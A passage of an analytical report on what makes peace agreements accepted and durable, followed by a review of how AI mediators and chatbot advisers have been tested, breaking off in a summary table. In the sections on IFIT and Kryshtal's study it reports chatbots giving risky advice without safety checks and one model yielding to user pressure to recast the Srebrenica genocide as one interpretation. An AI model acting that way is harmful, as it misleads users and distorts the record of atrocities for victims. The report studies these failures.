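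Krause and colleagues attribute this to links between women delegates and women's groups outside the talks. In Liberia in 2003, women's groups exchanged information with delegates and barricaded the negotiators in when the talks stalled. After the agreement, they ran workshops to explain it, and when disarmament faltered, they went to the camps and persuaded fighters to give up their weapons. In Northern Ireland, the Women's Coalition helped negotiate the Belfast Agreement and then campaigned for it in the referendum. But Ruby Miringka, the only woman delegate in the Bougainville talks in Papua New Guinea, had little influence on the terms despite her strong ties to women's groups.

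An effect as large as 90 percent is suspicious, especially since women had signed agreements in only six peace processes. One or two more relapses among those six would have changed the estimate considerably. The obvious rival explanation is that inclusion is more likely in easier conflicts. A government already committed to peace may be more willing to include women and civil society, and its agreement might have lasted anyway.

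The evidence against this explanation is partial. Krause and colleagues controlled for democracy, income, the war's intensity, peacekeepers and the share of women in parliament, among other things, and the result held. The six processes include those in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two very poor countries that had suffered terrible wars. Women also joined the talks in different ways, some as rebels, some as officials and some through protest. But none of the control variables measures how much the parties wanted peace, and the researchers concede that they cannot rule out selection with so few cases.

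The finding on civil society is even less certain. When Krause and colleagues included civil society in their analysis, it had no statistically significant effect, and in a model with all their control variables it was associated with a shorter peace. The two studies are not directly comparable. Nilsson counted only renewed fighting between signatories, while Krause and colleagues also counted fighting by other armed groups in the same conflict, covered seven more years, and defined inclusion differently. Still, a robust effect should be more likely to survive these differences.

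### More parties, more vetoes

Inclusion can also make a deal harder to reach when it adds veto players, meaning anyone whose refusal is enough to prevent a settlement. If each party independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting a proposal, two parties will both accept it 64 percent of the time, but five will all accept it only 33 percent of the time. Bloom and Dicker cite work by David Cunningham, who found that civil wars last longer when more armed groups can block a settlement. Walter adds that a government facing several rebel groups has a reason to refuse concessions to the first, because the others may then demand the same.

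The studies of inclusion cannot test this objection because they cover only signed agreements. Talks that collapse because too many parties took part never enter the data. Inclusion could therefore make agreements last longer but also make them rarer.

The effect of including a group in the talks depends largely on whether it gets a veto. A trade union or a women's group can propose terms, question negotiators and explain the result to the public without being able to block it. In some of the agreements Nilsson studied, civil society's only role was to take part after the settlement. Participation without a veto avoids the difficulty in the five-party example, where every party had to consent, but groups that negotiators can ignore may lend the talks legitimacy and get little in return.

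Leaving an armed group out of a settlement reduces the number of signatures a mediator needs, but the group can still block the settlement or restart the war. The 2025 treaties between Congo and Rwanda were easier to conclude without M23, but M23 still held its territory afterwards.

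## Durability: what makes an agreement last

An agreement can collapse within a year even if everyone able to block it consented. To explain why, researchers have examined how fair the terms are, whether they address what the parties were fighting about, and how mediators obtained the parties' consent.

### What counts as lasting

Durability is how long the parties observe an agreement and violence does not resume. A signature is weak evidence of durability because, as *Rebel commitment to peace processes* (2026) notes, some rebel groups back away from an agreement after signing it, while others carry it out. Durability also differs from implementation, which means carrying out the agreement's promises. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin (2011) call an agreement durable as long as it reasonably serves its stated goals, even if some parties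 violate it.

*Drivers of Durable Peace* (Wagner and Druckman, 2016) distinguishes a stable agreement, which ends large-scale violence, from a durable peace, in which the former enemies also repair their relations and rebuild their institutions. It gives Nagorno-Karabakh as an example of a stable agreement without a durable peace. The 1994 ceasefire stopped the war there without settling who would govern the enclave, and full-scale war returned in 2020. Researchers who followed the ceasefire for twenty-five years would have counted it as a success.

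### Equal terms in sixteen agreements

Druckman and Albin examined 16 agreements from civil wars, the earliest concerning Zimbabwe and the latest Sierra Leone in 1996. Coders read the texts for four principles of distributive justice, meaning fairness in how an agreement shares out benefits and burdens:

- Equality gives the parties the same.
- Proportionality follows a relevant difference between them, such as the size of each community.
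- Compensation makes up for past harm.
- Need directs resources to people who lack essentials such as food and housing.

Each principle was scored from 0 (absent) to 2 (the agreement would have been fundamentally different without it). The political scientists George Downs and Stephen Stedman had already rated the implementation of each agreement as a failure, a partial success or a success. They had also scored the difficulty of each conflict by counting how many of eight features it had, including likely spoilers, hostile neighbouring states, more than 50,000 soldiers and natural resources that the fighters could sell.

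The coders did not ask whether the parties considered the terms fair, so the scores do not measure acceptability. They come closer to measuring technical fairness. But an equal share of cabinet posts may be worth far more to one side than to the other, so an agreement could score 2 for equality without being envy-free.

Wagner and Druckman later used the same 16 cases and added a score for durable peace over eight years. Their correlations, shown below, can range from −1 to 1. With 16 cases, any value between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

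| Feature of the conflict, talks or agreement | Correlation with successful implementation | Correlation with durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the conflict | −0.66 | −0.72 |
| Equality in the terms | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Proportionality in the terms | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All four principles combined | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Fair procedure in the talks | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Of the four principles, only equality was clearly related to implementation. Druckman and Albin found correlations of just 0.16 for compensation and 0.10 for need. All four agreements with the maximum score for equality (Guatemala, Mozambique, Namibia and Zimbabwe) succeeded, and no failed agreement scored above 1.33.

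Over eight years, the difficulty of the conflict mattered most, and the relationship with equality was too weak to rule out chance. Wagner and Druckman suggest that equal terms help indirectly, by helping an agreement last through its first two years so that slower work on courts, police and reconciliation can begin. In support, they find a correlation of 0.80 between stable agreements and durable peace, but this is partly built into the measure, because their score for durable peace takes into account whether the ceasefire is holding. They had also planned to include economic stability, but left it out of the main score after finding it unrelated to the other components.

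### Problems with the sixteen cases

Druckman and Albin's original correlation between the four principles combined and implementation was 0.56, which is statistically significant, but the table shows 0.40, which is not. The difference comes from two changes they made to the data, both of which strengthened the result. They dropped Rwanda, where an agreement with one of the highest fairness scores had ended in genocide. They also downgraded El Salvador from a success to a partial success, although Downs and Stedman had rated it a success despite its below-average fairness score.

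They had reasons for each change. El Salvador had not carried out the promised economic and social reforms, and Rwanda's president had signed under coercion, which they call "false justice". But they kept Bosnia in the data, even though they say American mediators used coercive tactics at Dayton. If forced agreements are not a fair test of the theory, researchers should exclude all of them, under a rule they adopt before looking at the outcomes.

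This objection does not affect the finding on equality, since the correlation is 0.76 with or without Rwanda. The finding is still imprecise, because by the usual formula a correlation of 0.73 in 16 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9.

Druckman and Albin also asked diplomacy students to compare similar conflicts. The students rated Bosnia's agreement, which scored higher on justice, as more durable than Cambodia's. But they rated El Salvador's agreement as more durable than Guatemala's, even though Guatemala's scored higher on justice. Druckman and Albin argued that "on closer inspection" this result also supported their view, because Guatemala's fairness provisions were superficial and its agreement had not really lasted. However, they counted Guatemala as a full success in their statistical analysis.

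The coding relied on judgement, and anyone who reads Rwanda's accord today knows what happened in 1994. Two coders agreed closely on the fairness scores (a correlation of 0.87), but hindsight could have influenced them both. The implementation ratings also cover only about two years, while Quinn and Sharif found that fighting over territory typically resumes after more than five years.

The hardest problem is establishing whether equal terms cause agreements to last. Parties that already intend to live together may write equal terms and keep the peace because of that intention. Equal terms may also reflect a military balance in which neither side can dictate to the other. Controlling for the difficulty of the conflict lowers the correlation between equality and implementation only modestly, to 0.63, but the difficulty score does not measure what the parties intended.

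### Fair procedure

In *Equality Matters*, Albin and Druckman (2012) examined whether negotiations were transparent, whether the parties were fairly represented and treated, and whether they accepted proposals freely. Talks that followed these principles tended to produce equal terms, and the equal terms accounted for the relationship between fair procedure and durability. This suggests that a fair procedure does little to make an agreement last if its terms are unequal.

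Agreements lasted longer when they promised equal treatment, such as freedom from discrimination, or equal shares of political power. Equal measures for disarming and demilitarising did not have the same benefit. The commitment problem may be one reason, since giving up the same number of weapons can leave one army defenceless but not the other.

*Justice Matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019) expanded the sample to 50 agreements reached between 1957 and 2008. It found a path from fair procedure to fair terms, then to stable agreements, and finally to durable peace. Fairness had a stronger effect on durable peace than various features of the conflict and its context, whereas difficulty had been the strongest predictor in the earlier 16 cases.

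The larger sample deserves more weight, but it has the same problem with cause and effect. A government that wants peace will probably negotiate openly, accept equal terms and then keep its promises. These steps would occur in the order Druckman and Wagner describe even if none caused the next. What happens after signing may matter as well. Druckman, Vuković and Verbeek (2024), in *Rebel group legitimacy, ideology and durable peace*, stress the integration of former rebels into politics, which the parties can promise in an agreement but still have to carry out afterwards.

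### Whether the terms address the dispute

An agreement may treat the parties equally but ignore what they were fighting about. In *What Are They Fighting For?*, Brosché, Raattamaa and Lonergan (2025) compared rebel groups' public demands with the terms of 253 agreements signed between 1990 and 2013. The journal article *A substantive approach to peace* (2025) also focuses on the issues that rebels raise rather than the negotiation process.

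On average, an agreement addressed 43 percent of a group's issues. Only six agreements addressed all of them, and 30 addressed none. Demands for a referendum were addressed most often, at 69 percent, while no agreement granted a demand for separation. The coders accepted inexact matches. In Sudan, for example, the southern rebels had called for two confederate states, and the coders counted a promised referendum on self-determination as addressing that demand.

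Brosché and colleagues then estimated the chance of peace, which they defined as fewer than 25 battle deaths a year between the signatories, counting any alliance the rebels had joined as a signatory.

| Share of the rebels' issues that the agreement addresses | Estimated chance that peace lasts one year |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 25 percent | 78% |
| 43 percent (the average) | 85% |
| 75 percent | 94% |

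These estimates are higher than the overall record. Only 64 percent of the agreements in the sample were followed by at least a year of peace, and 53 percent by at least five years. The researchers' published coefficients reproduce the table's percentages for one kind of conflict, in which the rebels are weaker than the government but hold territory, and all other factors are average.

The relationship is clear only when the researchers control for other factors, such as the war's death toll and the number of demands. Without those controls, it could be due to chance in the main analysis. The result is also less certain at five years than at one or three, even with the controls.

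The scoring may also have produced part of the relationship. Nepal's government and Maoist rebels signed four agreements in 2006, and each counts as a separate case. The first addressed 6 of the Maoists' 23 issues, and by the last the total had reached 19. The coders carried issues forward from one agreement to the next only as long as the earlier agreements held. A peace process that survives therefore has more time to build up a high score than one that collapses early. Brosché and colleagues got similar results when they combined agreements signed in the same year, but many peace processes last much longer than a year.

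Even if the size of the effect is uncertain, a mediator can still use the finding by listing what each side has said it is fighting for and checking the draft against the list. However, the study covers only the rebels' demands, and the government might have no intention of carrying out a text that granted all of them.

### Consent under pressure

The Darfur Peace Agreement of 2006 failed this check, and its mediators also rushed the parties. Brosché and colleagues describe how foreign governments and organisations set one deadline after another and threatened to cut off funding. On 25 April, the mediators handed over an 87-page draft and gave the parties five days to endorse it, but the Arabic version was not ready until 28 April. Sudan's government and one of the three rebel leaders at the talks signed on 5 May. Within days, people in the camps for displaced Darfuris rioted against the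 agreement. The fighting intensified, and the rebels split into more groups.

Brosché and colleagues mainly blame the mediators for misreading the war as a regional dispute over wealth and power, when much of the violence was about land. But the haste could have ruined even a better agreement, and a slower process might have brought up the land issue. One case isn't enough to separate the effects of the misreading from those of the haste.

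Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires produced by outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when battles had consistently pointed to the same result, probably because the two sides could agree on how a new war would turn out. Werner and Yuen argue that monitoring, rewards and penalties will often not be enough if a party believes it could get better terms by fighting again.

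In the dispute between A and B, outsiders armed B and bombed A, which lowered the value of war to A from 0.6 to 0.3, and A accepted an equal split. If the outsiders leave and the old balance returns, war is again worth 0.6 to A, more than the 0.5 it gets from the split. But if they stay, and A expects to lose a further 0.2 by attacking them, reducing that value to 0.4, the split survives.

Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, found a pattern consistent with this in ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pechenkina argues that all three can make a party accept terms it dislikes, but only the more crippling kinds deter it from trying to change those terms by force. The results held when the study compared ceasefires reached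 under pressure with similar ones reached without it. Bosnia also fits the pattern, since NATO troops arrived to enforce the Dayton agreement after the bombing had helped produce it.

Werner and Yuen's result is therefore a poor reason to rule out all pressure, but a better reason not to use pressure to get a signature and then leave. They consider strong agreements insufficient, but *Intrastate peace agreements and the durability of peace* (2013), which covers periods of peace between 1946 and 2010, finds that the quality of an agreement's design has a significant effect on how long peace lasts. The two findings are compatible if good design helps parties that prefer the deal to war but fear being cheated, and does much less for a party that regrets having signed.

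### Mediation and later relapse

The political scientist Kyle Beardsley finds a similar trade-off in *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011). He argues that mediation makes an agreement and a period of calm more likely, but that the resulting peace tends to be more fragile in the long run, especially when the mediator relies on threats and rewards. These incentives weaken as the mediator turns to other matters. The parties may also have learned less about each other's strength and resolve than they would have without a mediator, and some accept mediation only to gain time.

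The usual reply is that mediators get the hardest cases, because enemies who can settle by themselves do not need a mediator. A simple comparison of mediated and unmediated settlements therefore makes mediation look worse than it is, as a similar comparison did for the peacekeepers Fortna studied. Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch argued in 2006 that this selection explains why mediated settlements tend to be short-lived, and that mediation itself helps settlements last.

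If mediators tend to get the hardest cases, that explains the later relapses more easily than the early calm, because the hardest cases should also break down early. Perhaps mediation postpones a collapse that would otherwise have happened immediately. The extra years of peace would still be worth a great deal to the people who live through them, but anyone who judged the mediator after twelve months would think the settlement much sounder than it was.

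### Who pays after a small claim

Civil courts provide evidence about consent outside armed conflict. In work published in the early 1980s, Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman compared small claims cases in Maine that were settled through mediation with cases decided by a judge. Defendants who owed money paid in full in about 70 percent of the mediated cases, compared with about a third of the adjudicated ones. McEwen and Maiman concluded that people feel more bound by an obligation they have accepted than by one imposed on them.

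The terms also differed, which complicates the comparison. A mediated settlement was often for less than the full claim, and it could include a payment schedule the defendant could meet. Neil Vidmar, a psychologist who studied similar courts, also objected that defendants who admit owing something are more likely both to settle and to pay, so mediation may attract people who would have paid anyway. McEwen and Maiman replied that mediation still made a difference after they accounted for such admissions. Without random assignment, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to consent.

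### Mediators who offer solutions

*What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), a study for Maryland's courts, looked more closely at what mediators do. Observers sat in on sessions and recorded the mediators' tactics. The researchers then questioned the participants and checked whether their cases returned to court over the following year.

Some mediators drew out the parties' own ideas by asking what might solve the problem and what they thought of each suggestion. The more a mediator did this, the more likely the parties were to reach an agreement, and the less likely they were to return to court to enforce it. Other mediators offered their own opinions and solutions. This had no clear effect at first, but some months later, participants whose mediators had done more of it were less likely to say that the outcome was working.

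The selection problem applies here too. A mediator may start proposing solutions because the parties are hostile or have run out of ideas, and settlements between such parties may be less likely to last no matter who proposes the terms. The researchers controlled for some differences between cases, but they could not randomly assign mediators' tactics. The sessions also took place on the day of trial and mostly involved modest sums, so the parties already knew roughly what they would face if they failed to agree.

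### From courtrooms to wars

The findings from Maine and Maryland, like Werner and Yuen's, suggest that people are more likely to stick to terms they helped to shape, or at least accepted without much pressure. Three differences limit how far the court findings apply to wars.

If the defendant in a small-claims settlement does not pay, the plaintiff can ask a judge to enforce the debt, and both of them know this when they sign. After a civil war, the parties need guarantees or a share of power in place of court enforcement.

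Paying an $800 debt also does not give the plaintiff the power to demand another $800. But rebels who hand over their weapons may face further demands that they can no longer resist, and having helped to write the disarmament clause will not protect them.

Finally, the person who agrees to settle a small claim is usually the one who has to pay it, whereas peace negotiators sign for fighters, voters and displaced people who did not take part in the talks. This is one reason researchers study the inclusion of women and civil society. Even if a mediator in Abuja had drawn every idea in the agreement from the delegates, people in the camps might still have rejected it.

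## What AI mediators have been measured on

Most tests of AI in negotiation end much sooner than studies of peace agreements, in which researchers may wait years to learn whether an agreement held. The AI tests measure whether experts approve of a chatbot's advice, whether participants endorse a text that AI helped to write, or whether people or simulated parties reach a deal. Of these measures, only the number of deals comes close to measuring acceptability, and the parties in these tests have far less to lose than a government or a rebel army.

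### Expert ratings of advice

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an international peacebuilding organisation, has tested chatbots as advisers to people in violent conflicts. For *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) wrote three requests for advice with help from experts on the countries concerned. In one, a Jesuit priest in Michoacán, Mexico, wants to start a quiet dialogue with a local drug cartel. In another, a teacher and activist in Darfur opposes both armies in Sudan's war and wants a civilian government. The third comes from a Kurdish moderate taking part in a dialogue in Aleppo, Syria.

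On 26 June 2025 the researchers submitted each request to the free versions of six chatbots: ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude (Sonnet 4), DeepSeek (V3), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Grok (3) and Mistral's Le Chat. Five IFIT staff scored the replies on ten questions without knowing which chatbot had written them, and five others reviewed the borderline cases. A "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so totals could range from −50 to 100. IFIT treats 50, the score for a "yes" on every question, as a pass.

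A month later, Bussemaker and Freeman repeated the test with the Mexican and Syrian requests, but first pasted in a paragraph of instructions on how to advise people in conflicts (*Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, 2025). The table gives the average scores from both tests.

| What the reply should do | June 2025 | July 2025, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Check the facts of the conflict before advising | 0.2 | 4.6 |
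| Check who the user is and what they want | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Focus on achievable results over ideology | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Consider alternatives to negotiation | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Acknowledge trade-offs | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Disclose risks | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Recommend seeing the other side's perspective | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Put local people's leadership and knowledge first | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Suggest supporting measures, such as building outside support | 5.2 | 4.9 |
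| Address sequencing | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The average total in June was 26.7. Gemini scored highest, with 37.8, and DeepSeek lowest, with 20.7. The replies averaged 638 words but almost never began by asking the user a question. IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025) gives examples of the risks. One chatbot advised contacting Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo without asking whether that would be safe. Another encouraged a civic leader in a conflict zone to "stay visible" and did not warn that this might be fatal.

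IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (August 2026) reported a new test of the same six chatbots on the original three requests. The average score had risen to 37.1. ChatGPT scored 47.0, Claude 42.0, Grok 41.5, DeepSeek 31.6, Gemini 30.6 and Mistral 30.2. All except Gemini had improved.

### What the rubric rewards

Cautious, broad replies score well on IFIT's questions. Some questions concern known causes of failed settlements, such as poor sequencing and lack of buy-in. But a reply can earn points for discussing sequencing even if the sequence it recommends would leave one side defenceless. The reviewers did not ask whether the cartel would agree to meet the priest, or whether anyone in Aleppo would accept the terms a chatbot suggested.

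Longer replies have more room to cover ten topics. Gemini and Grok wrote the longest replies in June 2025 and took the top two places, while DeepSeek and Claude wrote the shortest and took the bottom two.

Scoring only the first reply can also penalise a chatbot for asking questions before giving advice. A good human adviser might answer the priest with several questions and save the advice for later. That reply would score only 20 out of 100 if it earned full marks on the first two rows of the table and nothing on the other eight. In the July test, Claude's reply to the priest and Gemini's reply to the Kurdish moderate followed the instruction to make enquiries first, and both lost some points elsewhere as a result. Bussemaker and Freeman acknowledge that real users would have longer conversations, but they wanted every chatbot to receive identical input.

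IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the July instructions raised the average score by 17.3 points. That figure compares an average for two requests with an earlier average for three. On the two requests used in both tests, the study's breakdown shows a gain of 14.6 points. The researchers had also switched the priest's request from English to Spanish, so the instructions were not the only change. ChatGPT and DeepSeek reached the pass mark, scoring 59.7 and 50.3.

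The researchers based the instructions on the scoring questions, so higher scores partly show that chatbots can follow a checklist. That is still useful if someone in Aleppo gets a warning they would otherwise have missed. The 2025 chatbots with the extra paragraph of instructions also scored higher on their two requests than the 2026 chatbots did on three requests without it. A user's instructions may therefore matter about as much as a year of improvements to the models.

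### Balance and atrocities

*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) measured whether chatbots describe conflicts in ways that could deepen them. Failures included treating genocide denial as a legitimate point of view and overlooking ethnic slurs. The study tested nine set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, some with extra reasoning switched on. Each set-up had 90 conversations with an AI system that played the user for three turns. GPT-5.4-mini failed in 6 percent of conversations and Grok 4 in 47 percent.

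The failures were worst when the user pressed for balance on atrocities for which responsibility was well established. Five of the nine set-ups failed in at least 80 percent of these conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed in only 7 percent. In one conversation, a user said that Serbian partners objected to the word "genocide" in a summary about Srebrenica, where international courts have ruled that genocide took place. Grok 4 took the word out of the title and presented it further down as one interpretation among others.

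Mediators receive similar requests, since parties often object to each other's wording. An AI mediator that grants them may produce a text that more people will sign but misstates what happened to the victims. That text would fail Kryshtal's test but might pass one based only on whether the parties accept it.

Claude Sonnet 4, itself an AI system, scored the conversations, including its own. Two peacebuilding practitioners independently scored a sample, and Kryshtal used their assessments to calibrate the scoring guide. The study reports agreement of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this figure compares five runs of the same AI judge, so it measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy. IFIT had also tried using language models to score replies in 2025, but abandoned the idea because the models' scores were too generous.

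### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured endorsement by the participants themselves. Their Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements intended to express the common ground in a small group. The group might be discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler and colleagues describe the process:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
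2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, and turns the predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
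6. The system produces revised statements in the same way. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. The simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

The rule for combining the rankings affects whose views prevail. Suppose the second model predicts that three people in a group of five prefer statement A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer C to B and B to A. Under the method the researchers used, A wins because a majority prefers it to each alternative, even though two of the five like it least. A rule that considered only the least satisfied person would choose B, which nobody ranks last. Researchers explored a rule of that kind in an earlier version of the system, from 2022. If the statement were a settlement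 that needed all five signatures, B would probably have a better chance than A.

In the experiments, which appeared in *Science* in 2024, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. They approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and the groups were less divided after deliberating. The system took seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators took minutes. The researchers found similar results in a sample that matched the UK population.

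They also checked whether the statements simply repeated the majority's view. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the critiques, the statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. This may be good in a search for common ground, though someone in the majority might reasonably call it unfair.

A preference of 56 percent is a modest lead, and the researchers had trained the system for this kind of test. They used participants' earlier rankings to train the second model to predict agreement, and they trained the first to write statements like those participants had rated highly. More importantly, endorsing a statement on an issue such as the voting age did not change policy, and participants who regretted an endorsement could disregard it.

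In their later assessment, Tessler and colleagues see the system's main promise in making deliberation quick, fair and possible for large groups. They don't present it as a substitute for negotiation, and they say that public decision-making would require further technical, theoretical and experimental work. They discuss only using the system to write statements for participants to approve. People or other software would have to collect opinions and manage a live conversation.

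### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a project whose participants were much closer to a real conflict. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. They held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. About 100 people took part in these, and about 120 took part in a joint dialogue that followed.

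The separate dialogues were meant to build trust. The group that went first had to take part without any reassurance from the others, and the organisers chose the Israeli Jews because of the imbalance of power. Each group said which actions it would not tolerate from the other side and which it would refuse to take itself. For example, Palestinians would not tolerate calls for forced displacement, and Israeli participants said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

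One of the Israeli group's conditions was that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian organisers and facilitators reviewed this, some worried that it would prevent people from discussing why the attack had happened. They agreed to distinguish between justifying the attack as morally right and explaining its causes. This distinction, which they worked out in conversation, was probably as useful to the joint dialogue as anything the software did.

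The software helped find and word the points of agreement. Participants typed statements anonymously and voted on some of each other's. Nobody could read them all, so the system estimated the missing votes, then looked for statements with support in every group. One method scored each statement by its approval in the group that liked it least. A statement approved by 98, 95 and 60 percent of the members of three groups scores 60, while one approved by 80, 82 and 81 percent scores 80, even though its average is lower. This gives each group equal influence regardless of how many people it sends.

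That method becomes too strict when there are many subgroups, because a mistaken prediction about one of them can eliminate a good statement. The researchers therefore also used the formula behind Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to posts:

vote ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is person p's own tendency to agree, and i_s is the appeal of statement s to people on both sides. The last term measures how well the person's position matches the statement's slant. If one side likes a statement and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the votes and i_s stays low. The researchers looked for statements with a high i_s and little slant.

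Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then combined overlapping statements into clearer ones, keeping the participants' own words where possible. People from all sides reviewed the results, and the participants voted on every final statement. The researchers counted this last vote without AI estimates, so the count did not depend on whether the earlier predictions were right.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, and at least 90 percent of every group agreed with each one. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five messages to people in the region received at least 84 percent agreement. Support was highest for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination and lowest for demanding an end to the occupation and to the expansion of settlements.

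These figures are striking for people in the middle of a war, but the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues say that their results do not represent the Israeli and Palestinian populations. In the 2022 survey of the wider publics, by contrast, the agreement with the largest joint gains would have let settlement building continue.

The statements also bound nobody. The peacebuilders could call for a ceasefire, but they neither commanded the forces that would have to observe it nor held the hostages. General statements are also easier to agree on. An "international fund" can win 93 percent agreement before anyone has said who will pay into it or spend the money. Konya and colleagues expect methods that reward agreement to favour bland wording over terms specific enough for a peace agreement.

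The project had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed to the agreement. Konya and colleagues published only some of the results, mainly the statements meant for outside audiences, so readers cannot judge how many others fell short. Their evidence that AI saved time is more convincing. The models condensed the statements in a few hours, a task that can take months when several parties negotiate every word.

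### A dispute over a basketball jersey

Other experiments involve people who can refuse to settle. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 Americans each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey and wanted a refund, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They negotiated over the refund, the two reviews and whether either of them would apologise.

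The researchers randomly assigned the sellers to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5. After each message, the smaller one rated whether to intervene on a scale from 1 to 10, and the larger one wrote the intervention if the rating was above 7. The human mediators were untrained people recruited online and given the same guidance as the AI.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
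|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), but with fewer than 60 disputes in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The AI mediator had a clearer effect on the conversation. It suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. A typical AI suggestion offered two specific packages, such as a full refund in return for the jersey, with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to compromise.

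The AI mediator's interventions also reduced the average negative emotion in sellers' messages, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators' interventions had no significant effect. Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated the messages for negative emotion, which included anger and fear. Its ratings of anger matched people's ratings moderately well (a correlation of 0.58), but its ratings of fear did not match them at all.

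To measure joint gains, the researchers had each seller divide 100 points among the issues and gave the buyer a fixed allocation. The buyer put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping the bad review of the seller. Sellers put an average of 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the review removed. On these two issues, a full refund in exchange for removing the review is worth 57 to the buyer and 30 to the seller, a total of 87. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, the total is 53.

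Some sellers' priorities left more room for such trades than others. The AI mediator was associated with larger joint gains than human mediators when there was more room to trade, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Disputes that ended in impasse counted as zero, so the measure combines how good the deals were with how often the parties reached a deal.

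Both kinds of mediator could see the points, which roughly indicated the good trades, so the AI mediator faced an easier version of the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. Even so, nearly half of its disputes ended without a deal.

Money cannot explain many of these failures. Sellers earned a bonus that depended on the deal and got no bonus for walking away, so almost any deal paid at least as well as an impasse. In one transcript with a human mediator, the two sides had nearly agreed to exchange the jersey for a full refund when the seller lost patience with the buyer and the talks ended. Finding a better trade may not help much if the remaining obstacle is that one side feels insulted.

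Some of the refusals may also have come from the software playing the buyer. About one in five earlier disputes based on the same story ended in impasse, a far lower rate than in any of the three groups here. Hale and Gratch accept that their results may not apply to disputes between two people or to comparisons with trained mediators.

In earlier tests, researchers gave language models recorded disputes and asked the models what they would have said as mediator. Outside raters preferred the models' messages to those of novice humans. The live experiment is a good reason not to rely on such ratings, because the AI mediator could write better suggestions without clearly producing more settlements.

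### Preparation before mediation

Bergen and Kraus tested an earlier stage, the mediator's preparatory conversation with each party, and measured how much students trusted the mediator. Trust matters at this stage because a party that distrusts the mediator may hide its real priorities or decline to take part. But a party can trust the mediator and still reject every offer from its opponent.

### Simulated parties

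In some tests, software plays all the parties. This is cheap and lets researchers run the same dispute many times with different mediators. ProMediate, a testing framework released in October 2025, simulates negotiations among several parties over several issues. It measures how much the parties' views converge and how quickly and effectively the mediator intervenes. In the hardest negotiations, a mediator designed around theories of social behaviour increased consensus by about 11 percent, compared with 7 percent for a generic AI mediator.

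Convergence is a weaker result than acceptance. Suppose A insists on at least 0.8 of a territory and B will concede at most 0.6. If a mediator persuades A to lower its minimum to 0.7, the parties are closer, but there is still no division both would accept. A measure of consensus would show progress even though the talks would still fail.

AgentMediation, released in September 2025, simulates the mediation of disputes based on real cases. Its developers can vary the cause of the dispute, the parties' behaviour and the mediator's expertise. They report patterns that resemble those in human groups, including polarisation and "surface-level consensus". If simulated parties can appear to agree while their real disagreement remains, counting agreements will overstate how well the mediator performs.

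All such results depend on whether simulated parties behave like people. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compares the language, emotions and strategies of pairs of language models and pairs of humans in heated disputes.

### Stakes and follow-up

The table sets out who the parties were in each test and what they had at stake.

| Study | Parties or participants | What they had at stake | Main measure |
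|---|---|---|---|
| Bussemaker and Freeman, and IFIT's 2026 test | None; invented users asked for advice | Nothing | Experts' ratings of the advice |
| Kryshtal | None; an AI system played the user | Nothing | An AI judge's ratings of harmful framing |
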